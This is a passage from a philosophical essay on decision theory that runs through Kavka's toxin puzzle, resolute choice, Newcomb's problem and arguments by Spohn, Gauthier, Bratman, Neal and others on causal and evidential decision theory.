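CDT recommends Bet 1 because nothing she does now can affect whether P is true, and Bet 1 is $9 better in either column. EDT recommends Bet 2 because she is certain that if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses a dollar, and that if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins a dollar.

The past and the laws here play the part of Newcomb's predictor, with an R of 1. They were in place before the agent was born, and treating her options as open doesn't change them. The timing of her decision makes no difference either. An agent who follows CDT would be tempted by an early commitment to one-boxing, but not by an offer to bind her to Bet 2 a year in advance. By her causal standards, a binding promise can't change the remote past either, and it would cost her $9. CDT is therefore reflectively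 consistent here, although those who follow it always lose a dollar.

The strong thesis does not avoid the problem. Because P depends on her choice, an agent without option-credences has no credence in P, but the comparison of the columns does not use one. CDT counts outcomes that the agent is certain will not happen when it recommends taking two boxes against a predictor that is never wrong, so a causal decision theorist cannot consistently ignore the $10 win and the $10 loss just because the agent is certain that neither will happen.

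Adam Elga has turned the difficulty into a dilemma for causal decision theorists, who want to endorse two judgments. The first is that if you care only about telling the truth and are confident that a certain deterministic theory is correct, you must say yes when asked whether it is correct. The second is that you must take two boxes in a problem like Newcomb's, where taking two causally dominates taking one. Elga proved that no theory can imply both judgments if it evaluates an option by what would be the case if the agent took it.

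The trouble arises when you suppose that you do something other than what the past and the laws determine. If you hold the past fixed, you have to suppose that the laws are different. Then if you had said that your favourite theory was false, you would have been right, so you lose your reason for saying yes. If you hold the laws fixed, you have to suppose a different past, in which the boxes may have had different contents, and two-boxing dominates only if the contents stay the same.

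Melissa Fusco defends CDT by treating laws as predictors. She points out that the value CDT gives to an option can depend on how confident the agent is that she will take it, because that confidence affects her opinion about what the past and the laws determine. Elga's proof assumes that the agent's probabilities for what would happen under each act are the same in both problems. Fusco denies that they have to be. The agent reasons towards a different choice in each problem, and as her expectations about what she will choose change, so do her other probabilities. Those expectations are option-credences, so a causal decision theorist who accepts the strong thesis can't use this defence.

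## The toxin puzzle: being paid for an intention

An intention usually matters only because it leads to an act. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes an offer to pay for the intention alone. A billionaire shows the agent a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do her no lasting harm. He will pay her $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. She does not have to drink it to keep the money, and she is free to change her mind after she is paid. A brain scanner will establish whether she has the intention, and she is certain it will be right.

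The scanner replaces Newcomb's predictor, but it responds to her state at midnight, not to what she does in the afternoon. If she intended to drink and then dropped the vial, she would keep the million. The intention does not yet exist when she hears the offer, so her deliberation can still affect what the scanner finds. She would gladly put up with a day's illness for a million dollars, but collecting the money is surprisingly hard.

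### Why she cannot simply intend to drink

Kavka follows the agent's reasoning through the evening. At first she expects to take the money and leave the toxin alone, until she notices that someone who thinks this at midnight does not intend to drink. She then thinks she may have to drink it after all, which the money would make worthwhile. But by ten in the morning the money will either be in her account or not, and nothing she does in the afternoon can change that. So she decides to form the intention tonight and drop it after midnight. This fails too, because she can't intend to drink while planning to change her mind, so at most she intends to form the intention.

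Her son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests that she give herself a separate reason to drink. She could promise to drink to someone who would never release her from the promise, sign away everything she owns to her least favourite political party if she doesn't drink, or hire a hitman to kill her if she doesn't. Her daughter, a lawyer, finds that the contract forbids all such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the relevant facts. The agent then looks for evidence that earlier recipients of the offer won the money if and only if they drank, but she is the first to receive it. As midnight approaches, she grits her teeth and mutters that she will drink the toxin.

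Evidence about earlier winners would have helped less than she hoped, even if it made drinking look like good news, as one-boxing does in Newcomb's problem. By the afternoon she will have seen her bank balance, and she can learn nothing more about it by drinking. EDT therefore agrees with CDT that she should not drink at that point.

Her difficulty is that she expects to reconsider the question in the afternoon and already knows what she will conclude. Keeping an option open normally does no harm and is often prudent, but here it costs her a million dollars, which she loses before she can use the option.

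The puzzle still arises if the scanner is imperfect. Wapner (2024) considers a lie detector that tests what the agent says about her intention, and reports estimates that current methods correctly identify true statements and lies 70% to 80% of the time. At 75% accuracy, an agent who sincerely says that she will drink would receive $750,000 on average, and one who says so falsely would receive $250,000. Unless she would give up half a million dollars to avoid a day's illness, she still has a strong reason to form the intention, and forming it is no easier than before.

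### Reasons for intending and reasons for drinking

Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly voluntary. If an intention were a command the agent gave herself, she could watch the clock and give it at midnight. Kavka thinks an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting, which are features of the act or its consequences that the agent values. The million-dollar prize gives her a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, so she can't form the intention, just as she can't believe something merely because believing it would be profitable.

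This may be too strong. Rudy-Hiller (2019) points out in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* that people do form intentions for the sake of having them. Someone may settle a question tonight so that she can stop thinking about it and get on with urgent work. A defender of Kavka could reply that she must still expect to have some reason to do what she decided. Rudy-Hiller thinks the case of Ted, a character invented by the philosopher Alfred Mele, refutes this reply.

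Ted suffers from a curse that makes him drink any vial of toxin he comes across. He controls only whether he does so intentionally. His intentions last until he finds a sufficient reason to give them up. If the billionaire makes him the offer, Ted can intend to drink, and so collect the million. When the time comes he will have no reason to drink, but he will have no reason to drop his intention either, because he would drink the toxin anyway. Mele concludes that other people can't form the intention because they believe they will not even try to drink. Rudy-Hiller traces that belief to their belief that they will have no motive that could explain their drinking. A motive in this sense need not justify the act, since weak-willed people can intend to do things they see no good reason to do.

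Ted succeeds because he does not have the option of leaving the vial alone, not because of willpower. An ordinary agent has that option and expects to take it. Her lack of a reason to drink therefore seems to stop her from intending to drink only by making her expect not to. If she were confident that she would drink for no reason at all, she could form the intention.

### Spohn's reflexive decision models

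Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that CDT recommends drinking the toxin, provided that the agent counts her own decision among the causes in the problem. This departs from Kavka's view, which one might expect causal decision theorists to share because drinking has no good effects. Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976 and now recommends one-boxing on similar grounds, but he finds the toxin puzzle the more convincing case.

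In one version of the puzzle, a scientist offers an agent $10,000 for intending to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours, and a brain scan checks whether she has the intention. An ordinary decision graph has a point for each act or event and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Here one arrow runs from drinking to how she feels in the afternoon, and another runs from the scan to the reward. No arrow connects drinking with the scan, so drinking only makes her ill.

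That graph leaves out the decision. A reflexive decision graph adds a point for the agent's decision situation, which causes the act and may have other effects as well. Spohn draws two such graphs:

- In the late-decision graph, the scan comes first, and the agent decides when she is standing in front of the glass. Her decision determines whether she drinks but has no influence on the scan.
- In the early-decision graph, she decides before midnight. One arrow runs from her decision to the scan and on to the reward, and another runs from the same decision to drinking and on to the illness.

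Suppose that she would pay $1,000 to avoid the illness. Let c be her probability, when she is in front of the glass, that the scan found an intention to drink. Let R be the probability that the scan reads an early decision correctly. CDT then gives her decisions these values:

| Decision | Made after the scan | Made before the scan |
|---|---|---|
| To drink | $10,000c − $1,000 | $10,000R − $1,000 |
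| Not to drink | $10,000c | $10,000(1 − R) |

After the scan, deciding to drink is $1,000 worse than deciding not to, whatever c is. Before the scan, if the scanner is perfect, deciding to drink is worth $9,000 and deciding not to is worth nothing, and deciding to drink remains better as long as R is above 0.55. Both results follow from the same theory, and all the arrows in both graphs run forwards in time.

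These are the values of decisions, but Spohn wants to show that drinking is itself rational. He therefore removes the decision from the early-decision graph, which leaves an ordinary graph of acts and events. When a common cause is removed from a graph, its effects remain correlated, and an arrow between them records this. The arrow would normally run from the earlier effect to the later one, here from the scan to the drinking. But an agent who is choosing whether to drink treats the act as up to her and so deletes every arrow leading into it, which would remove the correlation. Spohn preserves the correlation by running the arrow from the drinking to the scan. He calls it a "shadow arrow" and explains that it represents the hidden decision behind both events, not backward causation. With this arrow, drinking has the higher expected value.

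Reversing the arrow is the most disputable step. Spohn defends it by saying that the timing of the scan is irrelevant to the causal structure. If the scan came after the drinking, the arrow would already point the right way. A more traditional causal decision theorist could agree about the timing and conclude that the arrow should never count. If somebody poured the toxin down the agent's throat, this would not affect what a scan showed about her earlier intentions, whether the scan came before or after. In Spohn's models, however, an act has only one direct cause, the decision to perform it. When the agent drinks, she does so because of the same decision that the scan detects.

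Spohn does not treat all correlations this way. In the smoking lesion case, he agrees with other causal decision theorists that abstaining is useless. But he adds a variant in which the desire to smoke itself causes the cancer, by a route that doesn't involve smoking. He says a rational person would not smoke in this variant, because she would not even have the desire. Kavka could object that people can't drop a desire, or adopt an intention, just because doing so would benefit them. With Spohn's model, the agent can work out which decision would be best, but not how to get herself to make it.

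The model also bears on the dispute about option-credences. An agent who knows what she has decided can predict what she will do, so a full reflexive model includes probabilities for her acts. When Spohn removes the decision from the model, these probabilities disappear, and the remaining model contains everything she needs to choose. He therefore still holds, in a restricted form, that deliberation crowds out prediction.

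### What it takes to be decided

Whether the agent can use the early-decision graph depends on what counts as having decided. By Spohn's strict standard, someone who has decided before midnight intends to keep to her decision until noon and refuses to reconsider it or even entertain the thought that she might. At noon she drinks the toxin without thinking any more about it.

Spohn grants that people change their minds. A woman may honestly intend to marry her fiancé and two weeks later be just as firmly against it. An observer can say that she decided twice. But when she accepted him, she could not have expected to decide again, because anyone who expects to decide again about the same act has not yet decided. He considers early decisions of this kind ordinary. People go to bed with a plan and carry it out in the morning, and they choose their holidays months ahead.

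By this standard, an agent has not decided to drink if she still treats leaving the vial alone as something she may do tomorrow. Spohn's everyday examples don't show that she could decide to drink. Someone who books a holiday in March expects to have much the same reasons for going in August, whereas the agent in the toxin puzzle knows at midnight that by noon she will have nothing to gain from drinking. She has to rule out reconsidering even though she knows what she would conclude if she did.

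### Judging the plan as a whole

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) argues that this knowledge need not stop her. He starts with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both men do better if they harvest together. The neighbour will help first only if he expects help in return. But the farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, and he doesn't care about his neighbour. Once his own crops are in, helping will only make him worse off. If he judges each act by its future consequences, he can't sincerely assure his neighbour that he will help. The neighbour realises this, so each man harvests alone.

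Gauthier argues that the farmer has misunderstood his reasons. The farmer should compare whole courses of action, and only those he can choose. He can't choose in advance to give a sincere assurance and then break it, because giving it sincerely involves intending to keep it, although he could still break it when the time came. The best course he can choose is therefore to give the assurance and keep it.

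By the same reasoning, the agent in the toxin puzzle should form the intention and then drink. Once she has committed herself, she should choose only among acts compatible with her commitment. Gauthier allows her to commit herself only if she expects that carrying out the plan will leave her better off than if she had made no commitment. The plan to drink meets this condition because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

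Gauthier supports his view with a comparison. Suppose the billionaire would accept, as evidence of her intention, that she spent the night strapped to a couch with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight in the morning. It would surely be rational to endure a miserable night and a day's illness for a million dollars. Gauthier argues that it must then be rational simply to decide to drink the toxin, which earns her the same money without the miserable night.

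His opponents can agree that making up her mind to drink would be excellent and still call the drinking irrational. Strapped to the couch, she has no choice to make in the morning, but without the straps she would be choosing to be ill for nothing. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, denies that the rationality of an intention transfers to the act in this way. Levy also rejects the suggestion that the agent gains a new reason to drink because she makes a promise to herself when she forms the intention. Kavka had already noted that such a promise would help only people who take pride in never releasing themselves from one.

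Gauthier's argument also relies on the fact that at midnight she can't choose to form the intention, keep the money and stay well. By morning, she can get that outcome by leaving the vial alone. Gauthier replies that anyone who reasons like this has a self-defeating conception of rationality, since a rational agent would have to outwit her own rationality to get the million. An objector, who he says might be Derek Parfit, accepts this and holds that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. Gauthier finds no contradiction in that position. He argues only that an account of rationality without this defect is available and therefore preferable.

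### Refusing to reconsider

Decision theorists distinguish two ways of planning over time. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will prefer at each later stage and adopts only a plan she expects to carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out because it is her plan, even if she would choose differently if she were deciding afresh. Edward McClennen is the best-known advocate of resolute choice. Rudy-Hiller names him and Gauthier as the most prominent dissenters from the view that an ordinary rational agent can't form the intention to drink.

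Lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare give an objection to each approach: a sophisticated chooser will give in to temptation, and a resolute chooser seems to have too little agency when the time comes to act, like a machine locked into its plan. A defender of McClennen can answer that the resolute chooser is able to put the glass down and keeps to her plan freely. But then she needs a reason to keep to it when the million is already in her account.

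Michael Bratman has looked for such reasons in what plans are for. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), he explains that people settle matters in advance because their time and attention are limited, and because they can't coordinate with others or with their own later activities unless they can predict what they will do. Constantly starting from scratch would defeat both purposes. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he emphasises that people often keep to a plan out of habit, without considering whether to reopen it. Such a habit can be worth having even if it sometimes leads to a worse result. Bratman limits this defence in order to avoid the charge of what J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship", which is obeying a useful rule even when one can see that breaking it would be better.

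The agent with the toxin is open to that charge. She has already thought the matter through and knows she would do better not to drink, so a habit of not reopening questions would save her no effort. Bratman also proposes a "no-regret condition", described in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes. Sticking to a resolution is rational only if, at the end of the plan, you would be glad you had stuck to it and would regret it if you had not. Someone who resolves to have one glass of wine at dinner and then wants a second can meet this condition, because she will be glad the next morning that she stopped. The agent who drinks the toxin does not meet it, because she ends up ill, with money she would have had anyway, and would have had nothing to regret if she had left the vial alone.

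On Bratman's view, then, she should not drink. According to Rudy-Hiller, Bratman also holds that an agent can form an intention for the benefits of having it only if she expects that it will be rational to carry it out, so she does not get the million either. A follower of Gauthier can object that an agent who drinks is not glad at the end that she drank, but is glad to be someone who drinks in such cases, because otherwise she would not have the million. Bratman's condition gives more weight to the first attitude, and the dispute is about whether it should.

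Richard Holton's account of resolutions offers a different reason for refusing to reconsider. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman 2016) describes the account as follows. Temptation often changes people's judgement inappropriately, and a resolution guards against this by pairing an intention to act with a second intention about the first. Someone who has resolved to exercise before work should not reopen the question while she is still in a warm bed, because she has good grounds to distrust the answer she would reach there. The agent in the toxin puzzle has no such grounds. At midnight, with a clear head, she already judges that drinking the toxin can do her no good, and she would judge the same at noon, so refusing to reconsider would protect her intention from a judgement she knows to be sound.

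Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, criticises both Bratman and Holton and offers a further account of how it can be rational to follow through on an intention that one would abandon if one reconsidered. On this account, someone who commits to a course of action expects her later self to be "swept along" by a story in which she carries it out. This describes many ordinary commitments well, but the agent in the toxin puzzle needs to have that expectation before midnight, when she can already see that the story ends in a pointless illness. If she could sincerely expect to be swept along anyway, she could win the million without Ted's curse.

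A refusal to reconsider is therefore easiest to defend when thinking again would take a lot of time or effort, or would probably lead to a worse judgement. Neither is true here. The only consideration in favour of drinking is that people who would drink get a million dollars, and this supports drinking only if Gauthier is right that the benefits of being such a person can justify the act itself.

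If the billionaire repeats the offer every night, drinking today may help the agent win the next million, because if she does not drink, she will find it harder to believe tomorrow night that she is going to. Even a causal decision theorist can count that as a reason to drink. But the reason disappears if she knows which offer will be the last. She will be unable to form the intention on the last night whatever she has done before, so she gains nothing by drinking after the second-to-last offer, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier offer, back to the first.

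## Newcomb's problem and the moment of decision

The agent in the toxin puzzle hears the billionaire's offer before the scan, so she has time to make up her mind. In Newcomb's problem, as most writers tell it, the agent hears about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. If she starts deciding then, she is too late to affect what they contain. The predictor is still usually right, so it must have found something in her beforehand that was connected with what she would do. Philosophers disagree about whether this was already her decision.

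### A hidden cause and an agent who knows herself

The philosopher Ellery Eells defended a form of EDT but thought that a rational agent should take both boxes. As Spohn explains Eells's reasoning, the forecast and the act are strongly correlated although neither causes the other, so by a principle that goes back to Hans Reichenbach, they must have a common cause. This cause may be unknown, but it can influence the act only through the agent's decision situation, because her beliefs, desires and intention together are the complete cause of what she does. She is aware of that situation, and once she takes it into account, her act gives her no further evidence about the common cause, and so none about the forecast.

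Philosophers say that the decision situation "screens off" the act from the forecast. In the same way, a falling barometer is normally evidence of a coming storm, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows the air pressure. Let D be the agent's decision situation, and let c be her probability that the opaque box is full, given D. Then

P(full | one box & D) = P(full | both boxes & D) = c

EDT's formula therefore makes two-boxing worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever c is, just as CDT's does. Evidential decision theorists use a similar argument, called the tickle defence, to defend smoking in the smoking lesion case. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a desire for cigarettes, someone who notices the desire (the "tickle") already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking provides no further evidence.

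Eells's argument works only if the hidden cause acts through something the agent can observe in herself before she decides. Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, describes a cause that does not, a way of deliberating that two people may share. Each can know what she believes and wants, and even which way she is leaning, without knowing what she will conclude. She learns that only by deciding, so her decision still gives her new evidence about the other person. Ahmed was discussing the prisoner's dilemma, but his point matters even more for Newcomb's problem. Everyone there knows the same rules and wants the same money, so if some people take one box and others take two, the difference must lie in how they reason.

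Eells had considered this possibility and rejected it because he held that a common cause can't affect which decision rule a rational person uses. Neal replies that this is true only if everyone has already found the correct decision theory. The debate about Newcomb's problem has shown that careful people hold mistaken views about decision theory for decades. Besides, perfectly rational participants would all make the same choice, so predicting it would take no skill.

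Neal changes the story of the smoking lesion to show what such a cause could look like. Everyone wants to smoke, and everyone knows that smokers get cancer more often. Researchers have randomly assigned people to smoke or abstain and found that smoking does no harm. They have also interviewed smokers and non-smokers and found no difference between the two groups' beliefs or desires. The only explanation left seems to be that the lesion inclines people towards a decision rule, such as CDT, that tells them to smoke. No tickle comes before the decision, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal would smoke, because abstaining would not remove the lesion. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) gives an agent's decision theory its own variable in the causal model, a notation that suits such cases.

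### Committed all along

Spohn replaces the hidden cause in Eells's causal picture with the decision situation itself, which causes both the forecast and the act, as in his early-decision model of the toxin puzzle. Each decision then has the value that EDT gives to the corresponding act, so if the predictor is accurate, deciding to take one box has a much higher value than deciding to take both. Spohn can accept this as a causal decision theorist because the decision helps cause the forecast in his model.

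Spohn changed his mind partly because of an old taunt that one-boxers direct at two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" David Lewis answered that two-boxers can't help it if someone has chosen to reward irrationality. Spohn accepted this answer for about thirty years, but it came to sound "self-pitying" to him. He now thinks a conception of rationality must be poor if its followers have to complain that the irrational get the rewards.

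An obvious objection to Spohn's model is that the toxin puzzle explicitly asks for an early decision, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem is already standing in front of the boxes when she begins to think. Spohn calls this the misleading part of the story. She may start deliberating only then, he says, but she need not decide only then. Perhaps she was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating. He compares the commitment to a belief nobody has ever asked her about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. The predictor could have detected her commitment by observing how consistently rational she is. Spohn admits that being committed without ever having considered the matter sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, but he insists that it is the only weak part.

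This is a serious weakness. Almost everyone who thinks about polar bears in Africa immediately gives the same answer, and would give it again a year later, whereas people disagree about Newcomb's problem and some change sides. Spohn himself changed sides, and he mentions that Richard Jeffrey, who founded EDT, changed his mind several times. If Spohn had met the predictor in 1990, it would presumably have found him committed to taking both boxes, and it is hard to see in what sense he was already committed to taking only one.

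Spohn's account is also of little help to an agent who has just heard about the boxes. The million is probably there if she was already committed to one-boxing, and probably not if she was committed to two-boxing. Her deliberation reveals which commitment the predictor saw but does not change it. Spohn says that she decides early "simply by being rational", which assumes that rationality requires one-boxing. A traditional causal decision theorist could say the same about two-boxing, and the predictor would then leave the box empty for every rational agent.

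### Decisions as extended processes

Another view, held by Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) in *The philosopher's paradox*, is that the decision begins before the forecast and ends after it. In their game-show story, they assume that the oracle Cassandra's success is no accident. They agree that a contestant should take both boxes if Cassandra has merely been lucky so far. But if her success is reliable, a causal chain must run from the contestant's state at the interview to the contestant's final choice, and Cassandra must be able to see where it leads. The contestant may change her mind several times on the way.

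Viger and colleagues attribute the link between prediction and choice to psychological coherence. On their account, a person is rational when her beliefs, desires and other attitudes mostly fit together and respond to evidence, and a decision is rational only if it fits with those attitudes. This makes people predictable. Someone with left-wing views is likely to support gun registration, and no one thinks this makes her less free. In Newcomb's problem, the contestant's psychological make-up influences both Cassandra's forecast and her own choice, so they consider it a mistake to treat the choice as independent of the contents of the box. They also object that the dominance argument would apply just as well to someone who had never met a predictor and simply found herself in front of two boxes.

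They compare a decision with a golf swing. Instructors insist on a good follow-through, although the ball has already left the club by then. It matters because a player can't produce the right first half of the swing without going on to the second. Suppose a golfer with a strained shoulder wants to avoid the follow-through. She reasons that once the ball is in flight, it has been hit either well or badly, and in both cases stopping will spare her shoulder. So she plans to stop at impact, and she hits one bad shot after another.

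The comparison helps one-boxers less than it seems to. The golfer hits bad shots because her plan to stop affects her swing before she hits the ball, and a causal decision theorist would also advise her against that plan. But suppose she swings fully intending to follow through, and feels a sharp pain just after the ball has gone. She should stop if she can, and the ball will land in the same place either way. A contestant who sincerely expected to take one box but reconsiders on stage is in the same position. To rule out such a contestant, Viger and colleagues would need to show that anyone who reconsiders at that stage must have been a different person at the interview.

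Coherence doesn't single out one-boxing either. A contestant who has always believed in CDT acts coherently when she takes both boxes. If she took only one, her choice would fit badly with her other beliefs, and Cassandra would probably have left that box empty.

Neal objects that the accounts of Spohn and of Viger and colleagues both seem to contradict the common-sense view that people can reconsider an opinion and reach a quite different one. He regards ample time to think after the boxes are full as essential to the problem and criticises versions that do not allow it. J. H. Schmidt's story gives the agent one minute, and Peter Slezak has suggested a predictor that would detect a decision from brain activity less than half a second before the person is aware of having made it. Such a device might be accurate, but we would learn nothing from it about what to do after careful thought.

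Viger and colleagues can accept that the participant may change her mind, since they think Cassandra foresees such changes. Neal uses "free to reconsider" in an ordinary sense that is compatible with determinism. They still disagree about how much of the later thinking was already present when the predictor looked. A person's education and temperament may make her likely to find a certain argument convincing next week, but she hasn't yet been convinced by it. Unless the predictor somehow works through the argument for her, it sees only the causes of her decision.

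### A predictor that someone could build

Neal thinks philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for so long because they have not asked how the predictor works. He describes a predictor that needs no future technology, which sorts people into categories and measures how often people in each one take one box. The categories might combine place of birth, height, brain volume and whether someone has taken a philosophy course. Some of these may influence the choice, and others may only be correlated with it.

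In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to group A, where 5% take one box, and 20% belong to group B, where 55% do. Out of every 1,000 people, 40 in group A and 110 in group B take one box, which makes 150 one-boxers and 850 two-boxers. If the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone in A and one-boxing for everyone in B, it correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make the two rates equal, it also forecasts one-boxing for 13.9% of A, chosen at random. It then correctly predicts 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers, far above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to favour one-boxing.

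Getting the data would take money and a willingness to deceive people. People may not act in a real situation as they say they would in an imaginary one, so the predictor has to persuade a large sample of people that they are facing a real Newcomb problem. At this stage it has to fake its record, perhaps by bribing people to say that it predicted them correctly. If it tells participants that its accuracy is 77% and then finds that it can predict only 70% of their choices, it starts again with a new sample and a lower figure. It continues until it finds an accuracy that it can still achieve after telling participants about it, and from then on its claims about its accuracy are true.

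The participants must not know too much. If a participant knew that she was in group A and how the predictor treats that group, she would put the chance of a full box at 13.9% whatever she did, so her choice would no longer be evidence of whether the box is full. But if the categories depend on something like a gene variant or brain volume, she may have no idea which one she is in, and the 77% applies to her. Her private knowledge is harder to deal with. If she thinks of an argument for taking both boxes that seems unusually clever to her, she may doubt that the predictor could have foreseen it. Neal works out what a participant should believe in several such cases. In one, the predictor's overall accuracy is 70%, and she knows that she has a trait that only 20% of people share and that the predictor knows nothing about. She should then expect it to be right about her only 56% of the time.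 If half of people have the trait, she should expect 70%.

### Why Neal takes both boxes there

Neal takes both boxes against this predictor, and he leads up to his argument with a simpler case. In the "impersonal" Newcomb problem, the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. It fills every box if most people in the population take one box, and otherwise leaves every box empty. Suppose the population is the adults of Toronto. A participant knows that 80% of them make the same choice, but she has no idea which choice it is. If she considers herself typical and takes one box, she should conclude that one-boxers are probably the majority:

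0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Taking one box is therefore strong evidence that the million is there, and EDT seems to recommend it. But the usual objection to two-boxing, that two-boxers end up poorer than one-boxers, doesn't apply in Toronto. Either all Torontonians get the million or none do, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers.

In the standard problem, one-boxers do end up richer on average. Neal's two categories show how this can happen even though taking one box makes nobody richer. The averages below follow from his figures:

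| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | $139,000 | $1,000,000 | about $770,000 |
| Two-boxers | $140,000 | $1,001,000 | about $231,000 |

Within each group, the two-boxers do better by $1,000. One-boxers do better overall only because most of them belong to group B, where every box is full. Taking one box does not move a member of group A into group B.

A real predictor would use many more categories, and nobody would know exactly how they were connected with people's choices. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, reading, diet and ancestry. The predictor is right 80% of the time, perhaps from looking at church membership, library records or bowling scores. Neal argues that if you knew all the connections between your choice and the forecast, you would clearly take both boxes, whatever the connections were, so you should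 also take both when you don't know them. He suspects that people are drawn to one-boxing because the possible connections are too many and too vague to picture, whereas the smoking lesion case has only two possibilities to imagine.

Ahmed rejects the inference from what you would do if you knew what was in the box to what you should do when you don't know. John Pollock described a case in which a single gene explains the predictor's success and a test for the gene costs $500. Pollock argued that since you would take both boxes whatever the result, you should save the $500 and take both now. Ahmed replies that you face different problems before and after the test. Your act is evidence about what is in the box before the test but not after it, so different acts may be rational. Assuming that this difference doesn't matter amounts to assuming that EDT is false.

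Ahmed is right that Neal's argument can't force a consistent evidential decision theorist to abandon her position, but it does make that position harder to defend. People often defend one-boxing by pointing to the money one-boxers take home, and with a predictor of this kind, the table explains that money without attributing any of it to the choice.

Treating her options as open therefore makes no difference to what this predictor finds, and committing herself early wouldn't help either. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give the example of a predictor that relies on the agent's DNA at birth. At any time after her birth, CDT recommends that she plan to take both boxes. An agent who follows CDT would not want to change how she decides because of such a predictor, but she would want to if the predictor was going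 to read her intentions.

### When the chooser may be the simulation

Sorting people into categories gives a predictor only limited accuracy, because some people's choices depend on whether they happen to recall a certain memory while thinking, or whether their pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal argues that to be right about such people 99.99% of the time, a predictor would have to simulate their thoughts in detail, along with the room they are sitting in.

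Nobody knows whether this is possible. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) says science hasn't settled whether quantum mechanics limits how well an outsider can scan, copy and predict a human brain, and he thinks known physics and biology are compatible with either answer. Neal points out that quantum theory rules out a perfect copy, but a rougher one might be enough. He guesses that a predictor could in principle create a conscious being much like the participant, and that for some people this being would quite often choose differently.

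If such a predictor did exist, the participant would have a new reason for doubt. Neal assumes that a detailed enough simulation of a person is conscious. The simulated participant would then have the same kinds of thoughts as the real one and believe just as firmly that she is sitting in front of two boxes. The participant therefore can't tell whether she is the real one, for whom the predictor has already filled the boxes, or the simulation, whose choice the predictor is still waiting to see. Neal finds it strange that earlier writers overlooked this. Lewis, who favoured taking both boxes, wrote in 1979 that the best way to predict his choice would be to make a replica of him and see what it took, but did not consider that he might be the replica.

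Let s be the probability she gives to being the simulation. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000, whatever is in the opaque box. If she is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. Suppose that in either case she wants the real participant to get the money. By CDT's standards, the advantage of one-boxing is then

EU(one box) − EU(both boxes) = 1,000,000s − 1,000(1 − s)

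If she thinks the two possibilities equally likely, this comes to $500,000 − $500, or $499,500. One-boxing is better as long as s is more than 1 in 1,001, so even a slight suspicion that she is simulated is enough. R does not appear in the formula because each version of her counts only what her own choice would cause, and need not assume that the other will choose the same way.

Neither choice is now dominant, and causal decision theorists can take one box without changing their views about causation. They must assume, however, that a simulated participant would care about the real one. Otherwise she would have no stake in what the predictor did, so she would consider only the possibility that she was real, and under CDT she should take both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in someone who is never sure which of the two she is. The argument also requires simulations to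 be conscious. If they are not, a conscious participant can infer that she is real, and Neal would then treat the simulation like any other method of forecasting and take both boxes.

One could also object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the agent is supposed to know that the predictor has already filled the boxes. Neal accepts that the rules can be read this way, but thinks that on that reading no predictor could be almost perfect. He uses this against EDT. One-boxing seems most compelling when the predictor is almost never wrong, but such accuracy would require simulation, and with simulation CDT recommends one-boxing too.

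Neal's last variation counts against the view that the participant and her simulation are one agent making one choice. In this variation, the predictor can't copy her exactly, so it runs three slightly different simulations and follows the majority. If all four versions of her choose at random, taking one box with a probability of about 0.9998, the real participant can expect $1,000,000.08. The extra eight cents come from the small chance that the real participant takes both boxes while at least two of the simulations take one. She could not gain them if all the versions had to do the same thing.

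### How far the argument extends

Neal finds it hard to imagine a simulation so good that the participant might be the simulation, yet accurate only 70% of the time. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that avoids this difficulty. It tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the box or leaves it empty at random. On tails, it simulates the agent exactly and acts on the result. It is right half the time after heads and always right after tails, so its accuracy is 75%.

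Estimating s, the probability that the agent is a simulation, resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and can't remember any earlier waking. "Halfers" say that the agent has learned nothing about the coin, so she should give tails a probability of 1/2 and divide it equally between being real and being simulated. This makes s 1/4. "Thirders" say that she could be the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails or the simulation after tails, and that all three are equally likely. This makes s 1/3. By the formula above, the advantage of one-boxing is $249,250 for a halfer and about $332,667 for a thirder, so both should one-box with this predictor.

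Cooper and colleagues then ask whether the method works in general. They compare CDT's advice with the policy an agent would have judged best in advance using EDT, which evaluates each policy by what it would be evidence for. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is one-boxing. They describe each problem with a dependence function, F(p), which gives the probability that some other part of the world will act in a certain way if the agent acts that way with probability p.

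One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma between the twins Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora has taken a drug that stops her from forming memories, and she has to choose twice. Her choices count as cooperation only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will do so on each occasion with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

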